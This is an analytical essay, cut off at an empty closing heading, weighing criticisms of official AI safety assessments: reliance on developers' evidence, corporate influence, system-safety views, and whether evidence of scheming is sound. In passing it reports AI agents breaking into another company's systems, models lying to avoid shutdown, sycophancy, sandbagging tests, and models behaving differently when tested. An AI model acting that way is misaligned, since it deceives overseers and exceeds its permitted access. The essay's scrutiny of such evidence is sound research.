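The main reply is that developers hold data nobody else has. They see how people use their models, run tests before release, and can examine the internal workings of systems that outsiders can use only through a chat window. An assessment that excluded their results would have little to report about the newest models, and it might miss failures as well as successes, since companies publish both. Ottenheimer's rule would avoid some of this loss because it would still admit a company's claim once someone else had supported it. A milder option is to include the claim and attribute it with a phrase such as "the developer reports". Under the 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report, writers are already supposed to acknowledge the limitations of the evidence they cite.

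Defenders can also reply that the assessors disclose the problem themselves. This defence is weak for the cyber box, because the warning is 20 pages earlier and a reader who turns straight to the box won't see it. It works better for safety methods, because a panel that tells governments they cannot verify developers' safety claims is not asking them to trust those claims. The objection is more convincing where assessors use companies' figures to report progress, as Bengio and colleagues did in November 2025 when they reported that the success rate of prompt injection was falling.

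### What research on corporate influence adds

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied how AI companies influence the bodies that oversee them. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and media reports, then read 100 news articles and marked every instance they found. The articles were published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They used 25 articles to check that the list worked and the other 75, all from Reuters, to count how often each mechanism appeared.

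They found 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate or avoiding the law, for example through contentious interpretations of copyright and privacy rules. The narratives that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

The study's setting is close to that of the official assessments, since governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report at the British summit and received its first two editions at the other two summits. But the study is about regulation and public debate, and it doesn't test whether companies changed a scientific report. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count of 249 comes from articles about four heavily lobbied events, so it can't give a rate and depends on what journalists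 chose to cover.

Their review of earlier research is more useful here. It lists ways AI companies can skew findings: selectively publishing internal research, designing biased studies, funding academics, obstructing independent research, and choosing their collaborators. All of these happen before an assessor starts writing. Their paper also describes arrangements that let scholars draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name, which is another reason not to rely on lists of affiliations. If these mechanisms affect official assessments, excluding companies from the drafting would leave most of the problem in place.

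### Company interests can favour alarm

A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to make its safeguards look good, because the argument that regulation stifles innovation is more persuasive if voluntary measures already seem to work. But several critics of the UN panel think AI companies also profit from fear.

Eryk Salvaggio argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Tech Policy Press) that warnings of existential risk work as "free advertising" because they tell the world how powerful the latest product is. Analysts and former government evaluators said in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, via PBS News, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

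Three of the Umeå researchers applied a similar argument to the panel's first thematic brief, about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) wrote that companies present failures of testing and oversight as startling machine behaviour, and that this hypes the models. In their view, competitors joined in by advertising that they could not safely test their own latest systems.

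These arguments about motive are hard to test, since a company that is sincerely worried would issue many of the same warnings. But they do make it hard to predict the direction of any industry bias. Fear of AI in general may help a company sell a powerful model, while evidence that its own filter fails may drive customers away. The most profitable position could well be that the model is dangerous enough to need careful handling and the company's safeguards are good enough to provide it. An assessor who accepted both claims from the same company would then overstate both the danger and the safeguards. So a developer's frankness about what its model can do is not a good reason to trust its figures on how well it can control the model.

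## The objection that safety is treated as a property of the model

Even completely honest test results describe only a model or a filter, and some critics think official assessments should describe the larger system it belongs to. Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) made this criticism of the January 2025 International AI Safety Report about a week after the report came out. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, includes managers' attitudes, the licensing of critical staff and the law's effect on accident investigations in its subject matter.

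### Dobbe's argument

Dobbe starts from the premise that nobody can tell whether a component is safe by studying it alone. For example, a model might correctly state the adult dose of a drug. The answer is harmless if a nurse checks it against the patient's chart, but dangerous if an app sends it straight to a pump attached to a child. In an earlier handbook chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe concluded that design choices about the model or algorithm can't by themselves make an AI system safe. Developers also have to analyse where people will use the system, whom it will affect and which institutions surround it.

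The January report has a narrower definition. In the glossary, Bengio's team defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objects that this boundary leaves out the user and excludes some available remedies, including staff training, working protocols and bans on particular uses. He concedes that parts of the safety definition, such as its mention of "costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings", point towards the broader view.

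Developers can test and improve a model's outputs without knowing who will use them. Dobbe therefore thinks the methods in the report address reliability, meaning how consistently a component works as intended. He mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback and software that filters a finished model's outputs. These may make a model more reliable, but he doesn't think they are enough on their own for a developer to claim that it is safe.

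Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Making parts more reliable used to be a good way to prevent accidents, because most accidents involved a failed part. In systems that depend on software, accidents can happen even when no part fails.

He gives face recognition as an example of reliability without safety. The technology has become steadily more accurate, but someone who wants to marginalise a group of people can do grave harm with a system that works perfectly. His example of safety without reliability is weather prediction in aviation. AI forecasts are sometimes wrong, but real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

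Dobbe accepts the report's finding that the best technical approaches have serious limits, and finds it unsurprising. He doesn't accuse the report of overrating any safety method. His argument bears on maturity because, even with many caveats, a policymaker who reads that "no current method" can reliably prevent unsafe outputs may expect a future method to do so, and may decide to fund the research and wait. If Dobbe is right, perfecting every method on the list would still not establish that a hospital or a power grid could use the model safely. He also thinks that unsafe outputs cannot be ruled out at the level of the model, and that organisations should either arrange their work so that bad outputs do no damage or reconsider using the model at all.

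### The curse of flexibility

This pessimism comes partly from what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limits like those of the steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they often patch it because competition leaves little time for a redesign. Eventually the limiting factor is what people can understand. Leveson thinks the worst trouble comes when no one involved knows what a program is meant to do, or even what it must avoid doing.

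Dobbe considers generative AI the epitome of this curse, since even its developers can't explain how a large model works internally. Other companies then build products on top of the model, which further separates the people who programmed it from the people who know the workplace where it will be used. Bengio's team described part of the same problem. Because one system may give medical advice, look for flaws in computer code and generate photos, developers struggle to anticipate its uses and to test it under realistic conditions.

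Dobbe concludes in a section heading that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but the text under the heading is milder. He answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, and suggests that building simpler models may be more logical for many safety-critical jobs.

His argument supports the milder version much better than it supports the heading. If hazards depend on use, a developer can't declare a model safe for every use. But if an unreliable forecast can be part of a safe flight, an inscrutable language model can presumably be part of a safe procedure too, such as drafting letters that a doctor reads before signing.

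But the doctor does have to read them. Bengio and colleagues reported early evidence in February 2026 that relying on AI tools can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A more accurate model might make this worse, because the doctor would catch fewer mistakes and see less reason to look for them. A test of the model alone would miss this hazard because it arises from the whole procedure.

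### What the reports already say about systems

The January report is less narrow than its glossary. In the chapter on risk management, Bengio's team called a system safety approach helpful and wrote that accidents can have more complex causes than a component failure, which is Leveson's central point. They described "safety of the intended function", an engineering approach that covers risks from systems that operate correctly. They also acknowledged that evaluations focus on the model and neglect its users and their circumstances. Even the glossary has separate entries for reliability and safety. Dobbe welcomes the passage on system safety but points out that it is missing from the executive summary, which is probably the only part many officials read.

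Dobbe also reads too much into the word "reliably". The report says that no current method can "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions", which he takes as a sign that it mistakes reliability for safety. But "reliably" here describes how consistently a method prevents harm, and doesn't imply that a reliable model is safe. The sentence is better evidence for his other observation, that the report concentrates on models.

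Other researchers have read the same series in nearly the opposite way. The paper *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) mentions the International AI Safety Report as an example of influential reports that often treat safety as an all-encompassing effort to manage the risks of advanced AI. Both readings are defensible, because the January edition covered a broad range of risks, including unemployment, energy use and privacy, but on remedies it kept to its stated aim of evaluating technical methods. Dobbe can reasonably regret that choice of scope, though it isn't an error.

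The February 2026 edition is closer to his position. Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures, including controls on materials needed for a biological attack. They also cover incident reporting, whistleblower protection and how leaders' incentives affect risk management. A separate section discusses how to build societal resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure.

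System safety analysis is one of 14 entries in this edition's table of ways to analyse and evaluate risk. The entry mentions hazards that emerge from interactions between subsystems, human factors and the environment. Dobbe informally reviewed the edition, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had previously co-written a paper with him on hazard analysis for AI. It is unclear whether his critique led to any of the changes.

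These additions answer much of the complaint about coverage, but they also expose a weakness in the alternative. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world, so the organisational measures are also immature. Dobbe can cite the record of system safety in aviation, road traffic and medical devices, but he gives no comparable results for general-purpose AI, and by his own reasoning success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another.

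### When the model acts alone

The weather example works because there is a pilot. Suppose a forecast is dangerously wrong on 5% of flights, and the pilots and instruments catch 999 out of every 1,000 of those errors (both figures are invented). The share of flights on which a dangerous error gets through is

$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.999) = 0.00005$$

or one flight in 20,000. Now suppose an AI agent makes the forecast and flies the plane, and nothing catches its mistakes. A dangerous error gets through on one flight in 20. To match the original arrangement, the agent would have to make a thousand times fewer errors.

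The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, said in January 2025 that the main purpose of general-purpose agents is to reduce the need for human involvement and oversight. The 2026 edition adds that their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. With less supervision, the model's error rate gets closer to that of the whole system, and methods that improve reliability matter more.

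Dobbe could reply that leaving an agent unsupervised is itself a decision about the system, since a company could instead restrict the agent's permissions, require approval before irreversible steps or keep backups. This is a good reply, and it means that unsupervised agents limit his argument but don't refute it. But each of these controls reduces some of the speed and savings that made the agent attractive, so many companies will probably keep looking for a model that needs fewer of them.

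### A definition without developers

Eryk Salvaggio made a related complaint in July 2026, arguing that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The complaint appeared in the same Tech Policy Press essay that described warnings of existential risk as free advertising.

The essay compares four official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The UN panel then defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning design or objectives. Salvaggio calls the result the "system from nowhere".

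Salvaggio gives two examples of how this affects the panel's findings. The panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Salvaggio replies that training on human feedback strengthened the habit and that executives released the product anyway because their business depends on engagement. The panel also described models lying to avoid being shut down, and Salvaggio replies that developers had written prompts that did not rule out lying as a way to reach the goal.

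Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, an article from an American think tank, supports the general point that responsibility looks more ambiguous when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Dobbe had a similar worry about the January report, which discusses malfunctions in terms of what users intended. Developers can often foresee malfunctions that ordinary users can't, so he feared that this wording shifts responsibility to people who can't prevent the harm.

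Salvaggio doesn't assess how mature any safety method is, but the argument matters for such assessments. If sycophancy develops in models, the obvious remedy is a technique for detecting it or training it away, and policymakers will want to know how well the technique works. If it results from what a company chose to reward, the company could change the reward or delay the release, and a regulator could require either without waiting for a scientific advance. In that case, an assessment that covered only such techniques would make the problem look harder than it is.

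This works only to the extent that developers know how to get the behaviour they want, and often they don't. Bengio's team wrote that researchers cannot yet specify abstract values such as truthfulness in a form they can use for training. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery. Salvaggio calls sycophancy both "engineered behavior" and a "byproduct" of a business model, and the second description seems more accurate. A company can be fully responsible for sycophancy in its model and still have no dependable way to remove it.

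The panel did take some account of human decisions. Salvaggio quotes its statement that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", and wants the next edition to start from there. In *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*, Johnson (2026) reported for UN News that panel member Sonia Livingstone presented its findings at a Geneva session on who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. The findings included sexually explicit deepfakes of children, which up to one child per classroom had reported across 11 countries in the Global South. The panel's evidence therefore reached a debate about accountability despite the definition, although the definition may still affect how governments word their laws.

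### A wrong question more than a wrong statement

Neither critic shows that an official assessment contains a false statement about how well a safety method works. Dobbe agrees with the January report's negative assessment of the methods. The wording that most needs correction is in the definitions and in phrases such as "have developed sycophancy", which leave out part of the cause.

The objection is much stronger as a criticism of the question "How mature is this method?" A research funder can sensibly ask this, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model also needs to know who will see its answers, what they will do with them and who will notice a mistake. The hospital still needs to ask about the method's maturity, just as the calculation about flights needed the forecast's error rate as well as the pilots' success at catching errors. Assessors could help with both questions by stating,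 next to any failure rate, the setting in which researchers measured it and whether a person was checking the output.

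## The objection that the assessments are too pessimistic or speculative

Some critics object instead that the official assessments, or AI safety researchers in general, are too pessimistic. They may mean that the risks are smaller or less certain than claimed, or that the methods for managing those risks work better than claimed. People often conflate these two objections, but neither implies the other, since someone can think the risks are small and also think the methods work poorly.

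The claim about risk has serious defenders, including contributors to the International AI Safety Report, but very few people make the claim about methods. An investment firm made it outright in 2023, before any of the official assessments were published, and two computer scientists made a limited version of it in 2025. Neither was criticizing the wording of an official assessment.

### Warnings against fear

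In September 2026 Joëlle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN panel, said at an event in New York that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The news agency AFP described this as a warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, a word Barral had not used. New Vision repeated AFP's word in its headline, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

Barral was answering a question about people who had left AI companies. One of them, Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. An engineer who left Google DeepMind in July had made similar comments. Barral wanted scientists to work out what they know and what they don't, but did not mention any official report or safety method.

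The panel's co-chairs took a similar position. Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of the world or as nothing much. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. The panel had published its list of "unsolved problems" less than three months earlier, so its leaders apparently saw no conflict between a calm tone and a bleak view of safety methods.

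Other UN officials have used stronger language. Two weeks before the New York event, the UN's human rights chief warned of a possible "existential risk to humanity", according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026). Some complaints that "the UN" is alarmist may therefore be about statements the panel never made.

### What makes a risk speculative

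Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the claim about risk much further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity, which changed society enormously but took decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. They think people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In that scenario, an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user.

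They call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected imperfect measurements, which later observations improved. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more observation probably won't turn it into 0% or 100%.

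They think it may be zero mainly because organisations give a machine control of something important only after it has done minor jobs well. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave a system like that an important job.

This is a good argument about systems that take instructions too literally. It is weaker against a system that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" that developers can address by examining the system's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and placing defences outside the model. But the official assessments describe interpretability and testing as immature. If Bengio and colleagues are right that models increasingly distinguish tests from real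 use, good behaviour in minor jobs is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in major ones. So whether this risk is speculative depends partly on whether the methods work. Defences outside the model are less affected, because a limit on an agent's permissions can block a harmful action even if nobody has noticed the deception.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes six of the essay's theses. It objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority, and it denies that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research and early warning systems, but they disagree with the AI Futures Project about how much else to do while the risk is still uncertain. The asteroid illustrates this disagreement. A 2% chance of impact was no reason to evacuate a city, but if a deflection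 mission took six years to prepare, engineers would have had to start within about a year, with or without better measurements.

They also think that probability estimates for AI catastrophe lack a sound basis. An insurer can price car insurance from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection is a problem for critics who want calibrated language throughout the official assessments. It applies less to safety methods, because researchers can count how often a filter fails today and check next year whether a forecast of its failure rate was right.

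### Critics who helped write the reports

By November 2026 the same critics were putting more emphasis on how far AI could change society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research.

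They criticise the belief that superintelligence will overcome every organisational and legal obstacle, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics. They object equally to treating existing institutions as fixed. They regard alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio of defences and call resilience the most neglected part.

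That is fairly close to the February 2026 edition, which has a section on societal resilience. This is unsurprising, because Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani are listed authors of Bengio's January 2025 report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to the October 2025 update. The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied part of the secretariat for that update. These roles don't commit them to the series' view of any particular risk or method, but it would be misleading to present them as outsiders attacking an alarmist document.

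The United States declined to back the February 2026 edition, but it is unclear whether American officials found the report too alarmist or objected to anything in the text, including its statements about safety methods. Bengio confirmed the decision and said that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. The country may simply have been retreating from international agreements, since in January it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

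### How good is the evidence of scheming?

A more technical criticism comes from the AI Security Institute itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and by 1978 researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

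Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has similar faults. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and overinterprets its results. Their example of an anecdote is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

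Their example of a weak control is a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Researchers told a model to answer certain questions wrongly, and it did, as one would expect from a model that follows instructions.

They have a similar objection to some shutdown experiments, in which a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down. They propose repeating the conflict with a harmless story, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the shutdown result probably reflects confusion between instructions more than any drive to survive.

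This matters for the UN panel, which cited laboratory cases of AI systems that broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* came out a year before the panel's report and doesn't discuss any official assessment, so it can't show that the panel relied on badly controlled studies, but it suggests that readers should check how well those studies were controlled. The authors say they want stricter methods because they take the risk seriously. Some of the later evidence is less artificial, since in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's real systems.

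The paper weakens the case for testing as a safety method, because a test that can't distinguish scheming from obedience is immature whatever its result. If Summerfield and colleagues are right, the evidence of scheming is weaker than it looked, and so is the evidence that developers could detect it.

They also object that a model which can tell whether a transcript came from a test does not necessarily know that it is being tested itself. This is a fair point about language, but it seems less important for policy because a regulator mainly needs to know whether models behave differently in tests.

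### A trial of biological misuse

Researchers have run a trial on biological misuse, which helps test the charge of speculation. AI models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such scores tend to exaggerate practical usefulness, just as a high score on a bar exam is weak evidence that a model can practise law.

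Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques. The core tasks were to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus (of a type not known to cause disease), which together model the main steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

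Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This evidence contradicts any inference from benchmarks that mid-2025 models would turn novices into competent virologists.

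The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have missed that effect about 64% of the time.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. The AI group also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps.

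Safeguards also don't explain the result, because the models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial is evidence about the risk from unprotected models and doesn't test any method for reducing it. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since their participants were novices and newer tools make fewer errors in biology. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the result is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, though it supports scepticism about a specific inference from benchmarks in 2025.

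### Are the methods better than the assessments suggest?

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the strongest claim that safety methods work better than people think. In 2023 it told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why a model gives the answer it does. Researchers' later assessments contradict this. More than a year afterwards, Bengio's team still called interpretability techniques "severely limited". Interpretability has advanced since then, but that doesn't show that the firm's claim was true in 2023.

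Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument, about the standard people use to judge the methods. They write that people sometimes judge technical safety research against the unrealistic goal of guaranteeing that a future superintelligence will share human values. By that standard, the problem looks unsolved. They think the research has produced "a great abundance of ideas" if the goal is to help developers and operators have fewer accidents. For example, a language model can check an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it, or a system can pass a decision to a person when its confidence is low.

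They don't apply this argument to the official assessments, but it fits some of the assessments' wording. The UN panel says there are no scientific guarantees that agents will not violate instructions. Suppose an agent without controls causes 100 serious accidents a year, and a set of controls cuts this to five. The panel's statement would be true before and after the change, so it doesn't reflect an improvement that most operators would welcome.

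However, having many ideas is an early stage of maturity. The essay gives no failure rates for these techniques, so nobody can say whether the controls in the example would leave five accidents or 80. The essay shows that assessors could use a fairer standard, but not that the methods would perform well under it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic than the assessments about training models to refuse misuse. They call this training "extremely brittle" and think the problem is probably unfixable. A request for a persuasive email gives the model no way to distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's code. Bengio's team wrote in January 2025 that no *current* method was reliable, which leaves more room for future methods to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and the screening of orders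 for biological materials.

The assessments do credit training with reducing harmful or biased outputs and with creating "friction against casual threat actors". This friction may be the best reason to think that official assessments understate the value of safeguards. The November 2025 update reported that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts, but that figure doesn't measure how many casual users give up after one refusal. If casual misuse accounts for most of the harm, a safeguard could prevent much of it and still score poorly on such a test. Assessors would need data on both kinds of user to judge this.

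Narayanan sounds more optimistic in slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*. One slide, on how prepared people are for catastrophic risks, reads "We have work to do but we're on track." That refers to society's preparations in general, so it isn't a claim that interpretability, filters or tests are mature.

### When waiting for evidence is costly

The main reply to the charge of speculation is that firm evidence may arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

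The biology trial shows how slowly good evidence can arrive. Participants started in June 2025, and the paper appeared almost eight months later, in February 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and participants had it for only about the last two weeks. A government that waited for the result before acting would have learned a good deal, but about models that developers were already replacing.

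The maturity of safety methods also affects how much evidence of risk a government needs. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost 50. If the disaster has probability *p* and the precaution would stop it with probability *e*, the precaution is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{1}{50e}$$

A precaution that always works is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, but one that works only one time in ten is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. So a low opinion of safety methods doesn't automatically favour strict rules, because it weakens the case for requiring those methods while strengthening the case for other precautions, such as delaying a release.

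Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting a number on *p*, and their objection has some merit. If informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the 2% threshold, so the formula can't settle the decision. But a government still has to decide even if it declines to estimate the risk, and waiting is one of its choices.

*Lessons from a Chimp* considers the related argument that because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept almost any data as evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that adjusting one's reading of the evidence to the stakes invites groupthink and damages the field's credibility, though they concede that AI moves fast enough to justify publishing some preliminary results early. Their reply seems right for a scientific assessment. An assessor can report that the evidence for a danger is weak, and a minister can still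 decide that weak evidence justifies a modest precaution.

Some measures are sensible on almost any view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest early warning systems, requirements to report harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour wider access to powerful models because it gives defenders better tools and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government deciding whether to widen access therefore has to judge how speculative that risk is.

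## Which statements are disputed and what would show them wrong

Few of these objections are to a particular sentence about a safety method, so evidence about the methods can't settle most of them. The table lists each objection with the wording at issue, if any.

| Objection | Critic | Wording at issue | Direction of the alleged error | Does the critic name a safety method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
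| Consensus hides disagreement | Tucker and colleagues | The UN panel's "broad consensus among its members" | Not stated | No, only procedure |
| Consensus pulls findings to the centre | Ressa | None in particular | Concern understated | No, only procedure |
| Capability claims rest on developers' evidence | Tucker and colleagues | Task lengths "doubling every four to seven months" | Not stated | No, only the source of evidence |
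| The panel took a company's word | Ottenheimer | The box on cyber capabilities | Capability overstated | No |
| The panel undervalues existing rules | Tucker and colleagues | Governance instruments are "fragmented" and "insufficient" | Too gloomy about rules | No, only laws and other rules |
| Safety belongs to whole systems | Dobbe | "No current method can reliably prevent" unsafe actions; the definition of safety | Wrong category | Yes: training on human feedback, output filters |
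| The definition of AI leaves out developers | Salvaggio | Chatbots "have developed sycophancy" | Companies' responsibility understated | Only as a cause of sycophancy |
| Fear is unhelpful | Barral | None | Risk overstated | No |
| Some risks are speculative, and people judge methods by too high a standard | Narayanan and Kapoor | None in an official assessment | Risk overstated, some methods underrated | Yes: several, including checks on agents' actions |
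| Evidence of scheming is weak | Summerfield and colleagues | None in an official assessment | Danger overstated | Yes: tests for scheming |
| Researchers have solved the "black box" problem | Andreessen Horowitz | None (it wrote in 2023) | Interpretability underrated | Yes: interpretability |

Only four of the eleven objections address how well a named safety method works or what it can establish. Of those four, only Dobbe's responds to an official assessment, and he accepts its negative evaluation of the methods. None of these critics claims that an official assessment overrated a particular safety method.

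By contrast, the third objection from Tucker and colleagues is that the UN panel was too negative about governance. They think it dwelt on the inadequacy of largely untested frameworks when it could have built on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. They fear that this pushes governments towards improvised measures, and give the example of a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Citing their article only as evidence that the panel was too optimistic about safety leaves out this objection.

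### Five ways to misstate maturity

An assessment can misdescribe a method's maturity in at least five ways, and different evidence would expose each.

An assessment can get the *level* wrong by rating a method's current performance too high or too low. The closest thing to a dispute about level is over interpretability, which Bengio's team called "severely limited" in January 2025 and Andreessen Horowitz had earlier described as a success. A trial with known right answers could test both claims.

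An assessment can also get the trend wrong. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the success rate of attacks on safeguards "has been falling, but remains relatively high". No critic in the table disputes this, but the accompanying chart of models released between May 2024 and August 2025 again relies on developers' figures. Independent testers could check the trend by running the same attacks on old and new models. They would also need to try new attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist familiar ones while attackers move on to others.

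Wrong *confidence* means that the wording is firmer or weaker than the evidence supports. The UN panel's unqualified statement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking" may be an example, because it is thinly sourced. Tucker and colleagues ask for calibrated language throughout the report but don't single out this sentence.

The clearest omission is that the executive summary of the January 2025 report left out system safety, as Dobbe found. Anyone can confirm this by reading the summary. It is unclear whether officials who read only the summary would have made different decisions if it had included system safety.

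Finally, an assessment can use a misleading category. Dobbe criticizes the glossary's definition of safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". No failure rate could refute a definition, so he has to show that this one leads people to bad decisions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since taken a similar position, writing that evaluators must examine "the deployed system including model, tools, environment and users".

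Dobbe made both of the criticisms of specific wording about safety methods, and neither is about how well a method performs.

### Why "promising but limited" is hard to refute

Hardly any real result would refute a description of a safety method as both "promising" and "limited". Suppose researchers train a harmful tendency into 100 models and then see how many of them an interpretability tool can identify. If the tool finds five, its inventors can call it promising because earlier tools found none, and limited because it missed 95. The same description fits if it finds 60. Refuting "promising" would require showing that the tool finds nothing and has no prospect of improving, and refuting "limited" would require showing that it misses nothing.

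The two tools are very different for a regulator. Say that one model in ten has the harmful tendency and that neither tool ever raises a false alarm. If the 5% tool finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model has the tendency falls from 10% to about 9.5%. If the 60% tool finds nothing, it falls to about 4.3%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 0.043$$

So the first tool tells the regulator almost nothing, while the second cuts the risk by more than half.

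The official assessments do contain this kind of wording. The February 2026 edition has a table of safeguards in which nearly every entry pairs praise with a limitation. For example, Bengio and colleagues call content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, then add that some attacks defeat them. The table gives no failure rates. The writers could reasonably reply that a single number would mislead because each entry covers a family of methods whose results vary, but they could have given a range.

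Some statements are easier to disprove than others. In January 2025 Bengio's team wrote that attackers could get around adversarial training with "low to moderate effort". Testers could contradict this by showing that skilled attackers needed months to break a model of that period. The February 2026 statement that safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts" is harder to disprove, because it would be true even if safeguards failed in only one context.

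### How people read probability words

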